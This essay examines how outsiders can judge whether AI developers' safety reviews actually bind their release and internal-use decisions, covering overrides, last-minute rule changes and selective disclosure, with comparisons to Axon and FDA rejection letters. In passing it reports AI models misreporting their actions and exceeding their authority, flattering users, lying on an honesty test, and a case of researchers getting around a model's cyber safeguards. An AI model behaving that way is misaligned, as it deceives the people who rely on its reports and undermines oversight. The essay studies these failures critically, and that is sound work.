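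A good test result after mitigation can also be out of date within days, as happened when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's new cyber safeguards. Anthropic had apparently waited for a test before the release, but the test missed something. The wait is still evidence that Anthropic's process affected the release date, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

### Models the public never gets

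A developer that refuses to release a model can still use it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can be dangerous before it is released.

How much this matters depends on why the developer held the model back. Anthropic was mainly worried that outsiders would use Mythos for cyberattacks, and a small number of known employees pose less of that danger. But GPT-6.1 Astra's failings, exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, are at least as worrying on OpenAI's own network as on a customer's laptop. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower one for internal use. Japan Today reports that Jain also insisted on safety in the company's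 own testing. OpenAI has not said which tasks, if any, its staff still give the model.

The best public information about unreleased models comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, more than three months after Anthropic finished training the oldest. One of them may have been released under another name on 9 November, when Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos.

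METR also measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's own index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card it published with Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

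The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models affect the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could have seen steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. He thinks that reading no longer works once the unreleased models are included.

Faster progress also makes a given gap matter more. At 1.9 times the old pace, the four months between February and June equaled seven to eight months of earlier progress, or 6 to 11 months using METR's confidence interval. A company could keep its waiting times the same and still leave the public further behind its own staff.

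Anthropic's employees report more dramatic gains. In informal polls, those with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index is also flawed, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

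METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. He also promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That report could matter a great deal here because Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the policy as setting a threshold for dramatic acceleration and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

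### Proposals to close the gap

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks of models they use internally, as well as those they sell. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Business Today reports that Anthropic's own 14-day version allows work on security and alignment to begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use.

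Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The boundary is often unclear. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable. An embedded evaluator could check a sample of the projects that used the exemption if the company kept a list. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on a more basic point. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so a wait of two or three months would be far too short.

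Patel supports the waiting period but would also bar a developer from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been on sale. Without the rule, he expects the gap to grow, because a leading company will expect more profit from reaching the next model quickly than from preparing the current one for customers.

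Patel argues that a model its developer can't trust with the public is even less fit to build its successor, since a hidden fault could pass into later models. This is his reply to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release. He argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model publicly are among those it must solve before using the model internally to build the next one.

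His reply works well for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would appear wherever it was used. It works less well for misuse. A developer can't release a model safely unless it can stop millions of strangers from tricking the model into helping with a weapon, a problem it doesn't face when the only users are a few hundred vetted engineers. A well-behaved model could therefore still be too dangerous to sell. Under Patel's rule, the company would then have to either give up using it in research or release it with protections that might fail.

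The rule would also put more pressure on safety reviewers. A refusal to release now costs the company sales but doesn't affect its research. If a refusal also stopped the research, leadership would have a much stronger reason to overrule it, and reviewers would know this when they wrote their findings. A refusal upheld despite this pressure would be excellent evidence that the process is binding, but there might be fewer refusals.

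An auditor doesn't need to wait for either law. For each blocked or restricted model, they can ask who inside the company may still use it, for which tasks, with what access, and who approved that use. If a developer held a model back because the model exceeded its authority, the developer should also have reduced the model's permissions on internal systems at about the same time. If engineers kept using the model as before, the developer protected its customers or its reputation without acting on the danger to itself.

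## Judging overrides and rewritten rules

When leaders override a recommendation to hold, the record of that decision suggests that the reviewers are independent, because they told their employer something it did not want to hear. It also suggests that the reviewers' findings do not always bind the company.

This double meaning makes a count of overrides hard to interpret. Suppose three companies each have five plans in a year that deserve an objection. At two of them, reviewers object to all five plans, but one company's leaders overrule 10% of objections and the other's overrule 80%. At the remaining company, reviewers never object. With these invented figures, the chances of different records are:

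| Company | No overrides | Exactly one | Exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers object, leaders usually accept | 59% | 33% | 0.8% |
| Reviewers object, leaders usually refuse | 0.03% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Reviewers never object | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A record with no overrides makes it very unlikely that leaders routinely ignore objections. But such a record is most likely where reviewers never object, so it may mean that leaders defer to reviewers or that reviewers defer to leaders. A single override shows that reviewers have objected at least once, and is about 50 times as likely where leaders usually accept objections as where they usually refuse them. A company with one override may therefore have a healthier process than a company with none. Three overrides are about 25 times as likely where leaders usually refuse objections as where they usually accept them.

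To tell the two kinds of deference apart, an auditor needs to know how many times reviewers recommended a hold. If they never did, leadership had nothing to override. If they did so five times and leadership accepted all five recommendations, that is encouraging, but with such a small sample, the formula explained by Eypasch and colleagues gives an upper limit of 45% on the true override rate.

### What a sound override looks like

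Since reviewers can be wrong, a developer needs some way to overrule them. Before leaders do so, they should write down reasons that address the reviewers' finding. A reason like "the benefits outweigh the risks" would fit any decision. A better reason includes a prediction that could turn out wrong, for example that the company's filters will stop all but ten serious attempts at misuse in the first three months.

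The company can then set a date for comparing the prediction with what happened, and have people who took no part in the decision make the comparison. Three months without a disaster would not prove that the leaders were right, because a 5% risk of disaster usually doesn't lead to one. But if the leaders' predictions are repeatedly wrong, they should overrule the reviewers less often.

Reviewers who disagree should record their dissent in their own words and check the final minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker article from April 2026 about a disputed vote on OpenAI's board. Holden Karnofsky, then a board member, objected to a new corporate structure and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might be a reason to investigate further. The minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI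 says several employees remember him abstaining. The vote was not about testing models, but a safety reviewer's objection could disappear from the record in the same way.

The executives should also tell the board about an override, preferably before the release, while a reversal would still make a difference.

### Advice that did not prevail

Axon, which makes the Taser, does not build frontier models, but it is one of the clearest public examples of a company acting against the advice of its own reviewers. Its 12-member AI ethics board could only advise. In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted 8–4 against it, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified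 the controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. The board had pleaded with the company to pull back. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, saying that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a conversation about a possible solution, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He thought it was unfortunate that members had left before the company had heard or addressed their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine members who resigned, said Axon could not have had a product ready for a couple of years. If he is right, Axon had time to consult its board and could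 hardly claim there was an emergency.

Axon paused the project only when most of its ethics board publicly resigned, on the same day. The board's vote and pleading had not stopped Axon's announcement, so someone who knew only that Axon had paused a weapon its board opposed might wrongly conclude that the process had worked. The members credit the board with earlier successes, including Axon's decision not to put facial recognition in its products, but when Axon rejected their advice they could do little except resign.

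The reviewers' position was less clear at OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw it three days later, and described the launch as "the wrong call".

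It is debatable whether OpenAI overrode anyone, because the testers' doubts were vague and OpenAI's rules gave such doubts little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) more to track progress than to block launches. An auditor who looked only at formal safety recommendations would probably classify the launch as go/go and miss the conflict between the testers' doubts and the user ratings.

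On 2 May OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. In 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, as one would expect under that rule, but it also had other reasons to hold the model back.

### A skipped review and a hurried one

A company can also go ahead before its reviewers have reached a finding. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up a joint process in 2021, run by the Deployment Safety Board, for reviewing powerful models before their first release. But in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval.

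Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to Roose (2024) of The New York Times. He said the safety board learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in the Indian tests, and the NZ Herald's copy of the article still includes that denial. After publication, Microsoft said more research had shown Kokotajlo was right about the model. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said approval came later. In the statement Roose quotes, Microsoft doesn't say what the board did when it found out.

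Microsoft had given yet another explanation in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may be true of the first tests, but it leaves out that the testing included an early GPT-4 by 2022.

OpenAI's board also heard about the test by chance. According to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes, as board member Tasha McCauley left a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss him briefly in 2023.

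The Indian test began before reviewers had made a recommendation, so leaders had nothing to override. In one way this was worse than an override, because leaders who override a finding at least know what the reviewers think. Late approval is also weak evidence of a strict review, because a refusal would have meant withdrawing a model already in use. A list of formal decisions might show only the approval, but an auditor can find such cases by comparing each approval date with server logs of when the model first answered a user.

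OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, but its leaders had set the launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests. The Post reported that the tests took one week, while sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days.

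A representative of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company should not repeat it. The team had held practice runs and arranged for evaluators in different cities to be ready. In April it had agreed with company leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

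None of these accounts describes an adverse finding that leaders rejected, and employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan suggests a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, even if the date stayed the same. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Rushed reviewers are less likely to find a reason to object, so the lack of an override is weaker evidence.

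An auditor should therefore ask how long the reviewers had with the final model and whether anyone had written down which results would trigger the fallback. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company's safety testing had shrunk from months to days.

### Changing the rule instead

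Leaders who expect a model to fail a safety review can change the rule before the reviewers apply it. The model then passes, and the company has no override to explain.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement for its AI Safety Level 3. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied that level's protections. The level no longer required security against theft of the model's weights by employees who had access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. It had applied Level 3 to Opus 4 because of the danger from amateurs trying to make weapons, and it argued that stolen weights were not a large part of that danger.

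The importance of the change depends on how many employees had such access, which Anthropic did not say. If the exception covered everyone who could run programs on the weights, it may have applied to much of the technical staff. The exception could also weaken protection against outsiders, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

The change may have an innocent explanation. Companies learn more about a danger as a decision approaches, so a late change can be an honest correction. Anthropic may also have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. But outsiders had only eight days to notice the change, work out its effect and object before the model went on sale.

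Anthropic had dropped another promise less visibly. In 2023 it said it would define Level 4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy described in general terms the abilities that would call for Level 4 but lacked the promised detailed warning tests. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. If Anthropic dropped the promise in October 2024, the timing is less suspicious than that of the security change, but readers were more likely to miss that the promise was gone.

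The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An auditor could therefore ask for the papers the board received in May 2025 and check whether they mentioned that Opus 4 was about to launch and whether it met the old requirement.

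Companies can also leave a rule unchanged and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two examples tracked by the Midas Project, a group critical of the companies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had intended to require these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure that ability robustly.

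The other example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. An exception for coding models may be defensible, but it would have been more convincing if xAI had included it in the original rule.

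### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy went much further by dropping the company's promise to pause when adequate protections were not ready. Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic and had helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

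Karnofsky argues that a strict rule can distort the finding that triggers it. If a worrying test result would force Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, everyone who interpreted the result would have a strong reason to find the model harmless. Without the automatic pause, staff could admit to a danger without forcing the company to stop. Karnofsky says he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition more directly, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

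Each side can cite Opus 4 as evidence. Under the strict policy, Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out a serious danger, so commercial pressure did not prevent an unwelcome finding. But that finding required safeguards Anthropic could provide, whereas a pause would have cost far more. Anthropic also relaxed one of the requirements eight days before the release, and if commercial pressure played a part, it affected that requirement rather than the finding.

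Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but draws a different conclusion. She thinks outsiders should write the standards and check compliance if a company can't be relied on to judge its own models when the answer could cost it money. She compares this with financial auditing, where companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors hold them to. She also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

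Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also included the dropped commitment in his public list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange. Flexibility may help Anthropic respond to dangers nobody foresaw in 2023, but it also lets the company continue in the situation where it had promised to stop.

Karnofsky has identified a real weakness in strict rules, but his remedy, the new policy, is an improvement only if leaders act on honest, unwelcome findings without being forced to. Independent assessment would address the pressure to skew findings more directly, though a developer that paused alone would still be at a disadvantage.

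Later evidence could help settle the dispute. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that its models have crossed dangerous thresholds. The company's promised report on where it stands against its policy will be an early test. If the critics are right, Anthropic may admit such dangers but carry on much as before.

The rewrite also makes it harder to compare Anthropic's record before and after February 2026. Continuing without adequate protections would have broken the old policy but might comply with the new one, so a drop in violations or overrides would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more cautious.

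### Four questions about a rule change

Developers should revise their rules when they learn something new. To tell a reasonable revision from an evasion, an auditor can ask how close in time the change was to a pending decision, who benefits from it, what reasons the company published, and whether the model awaiting that decision would have passed the old rule.

| Question | OpenAI on model behaviour, May 2025 | Anthropic on theft by employees, May 2025 | Anthropic on pausing, February 2026 |
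|---|---|---|---|
| When did the change come? | A week after a bad launch | Eight days before the release of Opus 4 | In the month it first had Mythos-class models |
| Who benefits? | Users, since more problems can block a launch | Anthropic, which has less to protect against | Anthropic, which need not stop while rivals continue |
| Did it publish reasons? | Yes, and it admitted a mistake | Yes, but not for the timing | Yes, including the pressure from competitors |
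| Would the model have passed the old rule? | It did pass, and might have failed the new one | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's change is the least suspicious because it came after a failure and made future launches harder to approve. But a company can announce a stricter rule to calm its critics and then ignore it, so an auditor should check whether OpenAI has since blocked or delayed launches because of such behaviour.

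The timing of Anthropic's rewrite is worth checking, but it may be a coincidence. Anthropic did not use the looser policy to rush out the Mythos-class models, since the public didn't get them until June. It could still have benefited by continuing to develop them and use them internally. An auditor would compare the date of the new policy's first draft with the date when Anthropic learned what the models could do.

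The fourth question matters most, and the developer can answer it by having its reviewers assess the pending model under both versions of the rule. If the model passes both, the change made no difference to that decision. If it fails the old version and passes the new one, the auditor should count the change as an override by the people who approved it, because otherwise a company could avoid recording overrides by editing its rules. Those people should then have to give written reasons, record any dissent, tell the board about the pending model and arrange a later review.

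A developer can avoid most of this suspicion by applying looser rules only to models it has not begun to test. Stricter rules can apply at once. If the developer must correct an error in the rules sooner, it can publish the results under both versions before the release.

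## How selective disclosure distorts the record

Selective disclosure means publishing some true entries of a record and withholding others. A developer that records every override honestly can still mislead outsiders this way, because accurate announcements can together give a badly wrong impression.

Suppose that safety conflicts with a developer's other goals in ten cases in a year and prevails in four of them. The developer announces three of the four wins and none of the six losses, but each loss has a 10% chance of leaking. Outsiders then learn of three wins and, on average, 0.6 losses. Safety seems to prevail in about 83% of cases (3 out of 3.6), although the true rate is 40%.

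The size of the error depends on how much likelier a win is to become public than a loss:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of wins that become public ÷ share of losses that become public)

Here the true odds of a win are 4 to 6, and wins are 7.5 times as likely as losses to become public, so the apparent odds are 5 to 1. A developer that published a random 10% of its wins and a random 10% of its losses would give outsiders a small but unbiased sample.

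The chance that none of the six losses leaks is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so outsiders would see no losses in just over half of all years.

Selective disclosure also changes the likelihood ratios. Earlier, safety prevailed in 80% of conflicts at a binding developer and 20% at a rubber stamp, so each win for safety favoured "binding" by 4 to 1. If both developers publish 75% of wins and 10% of losses leak, safety prevails in 97% of the publicly known cases at the binding developer and 65% at the rubber stamp. For someone who doesn't know how many conflicts there were, a published win then favours "binding" by only about 1.5 to 1. Five wins in a row would favour it by about 7 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 if the record were complete. A leaked loss would favour "rubber stamp" by about 11 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a loss in a complete record.

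### Why silence does not expose the developer

Readers could try to protect themselves by assuming the worst of any developer that says nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion forces nearly everyone to disclose.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 disclose their averages. An employer would guess that a silent student has a 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, the employer's guess falls to 2.45, and more students disclose. This continues until the employer assumes that any silent student has the lowest average, 2.0.

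The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, that students can't lie about their grades, and that the employer knows every student has grades. The last condition rarely holds for an AI developer, because outsiders don't usually know how many conflicts it had or whether anyone wrote down how they ended.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers withhold facts whose release would not harm the business, such as earnings forecasts. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Investors therefore judge silence less harshly than they would if they knew the manager was hiding something, which makes hiding bad news worthwhile.

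To apply Dye's model to AI developers, give each one a score from 0 to 1 for the share of conflicts in which safety prevailed, and suppose the scores are spread evenly. With probability p, a developer has no record to publish. The public judges a developer by its published score or, if it is silent, by the average score of all silent developers. Let T be the score at which publishing and silence are equally attractive. T must then equal the average among silent developers:

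T = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × T × T/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × T]

In a simple model, safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share p of developers have no record to disclose, and the rest hide any score below T. Developers without a record average ½, and those hiding a score average T/2. If readers judge every silent developer by the average score of the whole silent group, developers gain by hiding only scores below that average. T therefore equals that average, which gives T = √p ÷ (1 + √p).

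| Chance that a record exists | Developers stay silent below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Suppose a developer's safety process prevailed in 40% of conflicts. If the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a record exists, the developer does better by saying nothing, because the public will then estimate that the process prevailed in 41% of conflicts. If the public is 90% sure that a record exists, silence lowers that estimate to 24%, so the developer does better by publishing.

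A real developer can also publish only part of its record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model in which a sender has separate good and bad signals and may reveal any of them. In this model too, the sender doesn't reveal everything if the audience doesn't know how many signals exist. A developer that announces three successes could be hiding no failures or thirty.

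Developers do sometimes disclose decisions that reflect badly on them. Smith points out that company managers often release bad news, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. For example, OpenAI admitted that it was wrong to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o, but millions of users could already see that fault. A decision to override safety concerns that affected only a training run would be much easier to keep quiet.

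### What drug companies left out

Nobody has measured how often AI developers disclose their wins and losses. The best available comparison comes from the drug industry. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For many years the FDA didn't publish letters about drugs still awaiting approval, so investors and patients depended on what the company chose to tell them.

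Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) worked for the FDA, so they could read both its letters declining to approve new drugs and the companies' announcements about them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* covers all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. The researchers split the letters and any press releases into separate statements, sorted these into seven subject areas with 64 subdivisions, and checked which of the FDA's statements also appeared in the company's announcement.

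| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters with no press release | 11 of 61 |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 |
| FDA statements that appeared in a press release | 14% |
| Safety and efficacy concerns that appeared | 15% |
| Requests for a new safety or efficacy trial that appeared | 59% of 32 |
| Findings of higher death rates among treated patients that appeared | 1 of 7 |

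In 24 of the 61 cases, the public learned none of the FDA's stated reasons from a press release. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) compares the missing press releases to unpublished clinical trials. Lurie added in comments published in The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the press releases clearly said the company could not yet sell the drug.

A press release is too short to repeat every technical complaint in a long letter, so the 14% figure is a poor measure of dishonesty. Brevity is a weaker excuse for leaving out a higher death rate, because reporting it takes one sentence.

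Companies announced 82% of the rejections but far fewer of the reasons for them. An AI developer does something similar when it announces a delay without publishing the safety finding that led to it.

Companies can be even less open about decisions that attract less attention. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) studied letters that the FDA sends within 60 days when an application is too incomplete to review. Companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them, even though the researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure. By July 2019, 66 of the letters were still secret.

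The two samples differ, but Dye's model suggests one reason for the gap between 82% and 16%. Investors often know roughly when a final decision on a drug is due, so a long silence after that date would make them suspicious. Fewer people may be expecting a letter at the start of the review.

### After the regulator published the letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and called the step "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most of the letters were already public and that all of them concerned drugs the agency had later approved. The release was selective because it left out every drug that had failed to reach the market. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency,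 Act II*).

Companies then seem to have become more open. Disc Medicine published its own letter in February 2026 when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, an analyst said biotech companies had usually behaved differently. According to PharmaVoice, Ascelia Pharma at first gave few details of its rejection but issued a fuller statement days after the FDA posted the letter. These are two individual cases, and the analysts BioSpace quoted were giving their impressions. One of them, Ritu Baral, had not yet seen a formal quantitative study.

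The FDA has also been inconsistent in publishing its drug rejection letters. It paused publication in April 2026 after an unnamed company complained about confidential information in the letters, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). It posted 14 more on 10 July, some of them heavily redacted. PharmaVoice found that an announcement by the drug company Galderma contained more information than its published letter, so an official document isn't always the more complete source.

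Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies and the FDA will both write differently now that they expect the public to read the letters. Safety reviewers at an AI company may likewise choose milder words for a finding they expect to see in the newspapers.

Outsiders can't repeat Lurie's comparison for AI developers, because a developer's own staff usually write the safety finding and the developer keeps it. In Lurie's comparison, the FDA had its own copy of every letter.

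### Two lists of nine

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Dario Amodei argued in public about Anthropic's record. They began after someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Calvin listed nine things that he thought counted against the company, and Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said were good for safety and commercially costly. Zvi Mowshowitz published both lists, which fall into these groups:

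| Kind of decision | Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
|---|---|---|
| Release or protection of particular models | Strict biological filters; the staged release of Mythos-class models | None |
| The company's own safety rules | None | The dropped pause commitment; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment |
| Laws and lobbying | Support for California's SB 53 safety law; a call for government power to block models; support for chip export controls | The leaked draft bill; a letter to Congress about security incidents, which Anthropic later walked back |
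| Business and research | No sales to companies under Chinese control; a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | A team designing chips; $500 billion of computing deals; heavy spending on AI research; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks |
| Public statements and disputes | A clash with the US Department of War; detailed reports on risks | The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" |

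Amodei claimed that his items "far outweigh" Calvin's, but the lists can't show whether that is true, because each man chose examples that supported one side. The equal numbers show only that Amodei stopped at nine. Both lists could come from a company that made 30 decisions in favour of safety and 10 against, or from one that made 10 in favour and 60 against.

The lists can disprove extreme claims. If Amodei's account of the staged release is right, Anthropic does sometimes give up revenue for safety. If Calvin's account of the letter to Congress is right, the company has sometimes described its incidents too favorably. But most people who follow the industry probably already believed both.

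Only two of the 18 items, the filters and the staged release, are decisions about whether and how to release a model. The others may matter more to the public, but they can't show how often a safety finding overrides a launch plan. Calvin would presumably have listed a case of Anthropic overruling its reviewers if he had known of one. Its absence from his list is weak evidence that this never happened, since he can't see the company's internal decisions.

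Calvin's criticism was mainly about lobbying, spending and rules, and Amodei may have picked examples to suit that argument. So listing only two doesn't show that he had no others, even though he could see any others. Asking for a list of every model that reviewers had held back in the past year would have been a better test.

Amodei's concessions are more informative than his examples because he had a reason not to make them. He agreed that Anthropic could have done better with the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill. He defended the two rule changes and called the remaining four items ordinary business.

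The draft bill also shows how much Calvin's side of the record depends on chance. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices before a version reached the press. Without the leak, Calvin would have had one fewer item for the list and perhaps no reason to write it.

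### Why a developer might hide a real block

Public evidence can also make a developer look worse than it is. Suppose safety prevails in eight of ten conflicts, but the developer announces only 10% of these wins and half of the losses leak. On average, outsiders would see 0.8 wins and 1 loss, so safety would appear to prevail 44% of the time instead of 80%. On the public record, this developer looks far worse than the one where safety actually prevails in 40% of conflicts.

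The developer may be protecting trade secrets. Explaining why it blocked a model might reveal a new training method or an ability its rivals don't know is possible. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) develops a theory of selective disclosure for managers who hold both this kind of information and information that is harmless to disclose.

The model of silent developers can include such a cost. If every developer has a record, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs c on the same scale, developers publish only if they score above 2c. At a cost of 0.2, everyone below 0.4 stays silent, including developers with middling records. At 0.5 or more, even a developer with a perfect record stays silent.

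A developer may also keep quiet about blocking a model to avoid causing alarm. Galderma's shares fell nearly 6% when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug, although the company said none of the agency's concerns were about safety or efficacy. An AI developer that announces a block tells customers that it built something dangerous, and they may wonder whether the similar models they already use are dangerous too. After the US government acted within a day against Claude Fable 5, a company might well prefer to drop a model quietly.

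Lawyers may advise silence too. *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), which the law firm Debevoise wrote for drug companies, warns that investors may sue if a company's statements look incomplete beside the published letters. An AI developer that announces that it blocked a model takes on a similar risk if it leaves something out. If an older model with the same fault later harms someone, the announcement could also help prove that the company knew about the danger.

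All these motives are plausible, so a developer that has blocked nothing could cite them too. A developer's claim to have stopped more than it can disclose should not raise anyone's estimate of how much it has stopped until someone with access to the cases has confirmed it. Drug regulation offers a way to limit claims of secrecy. According to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the European Medicines Agency makes companies justify each passage they want removed and then decides for itself whether to remove it.

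### Corrections an outsider can make

The full remedy for selective disclosure is a complete register of decisions that outsiders can check. Without one, journalists and regulators can still make the public record less misleading.

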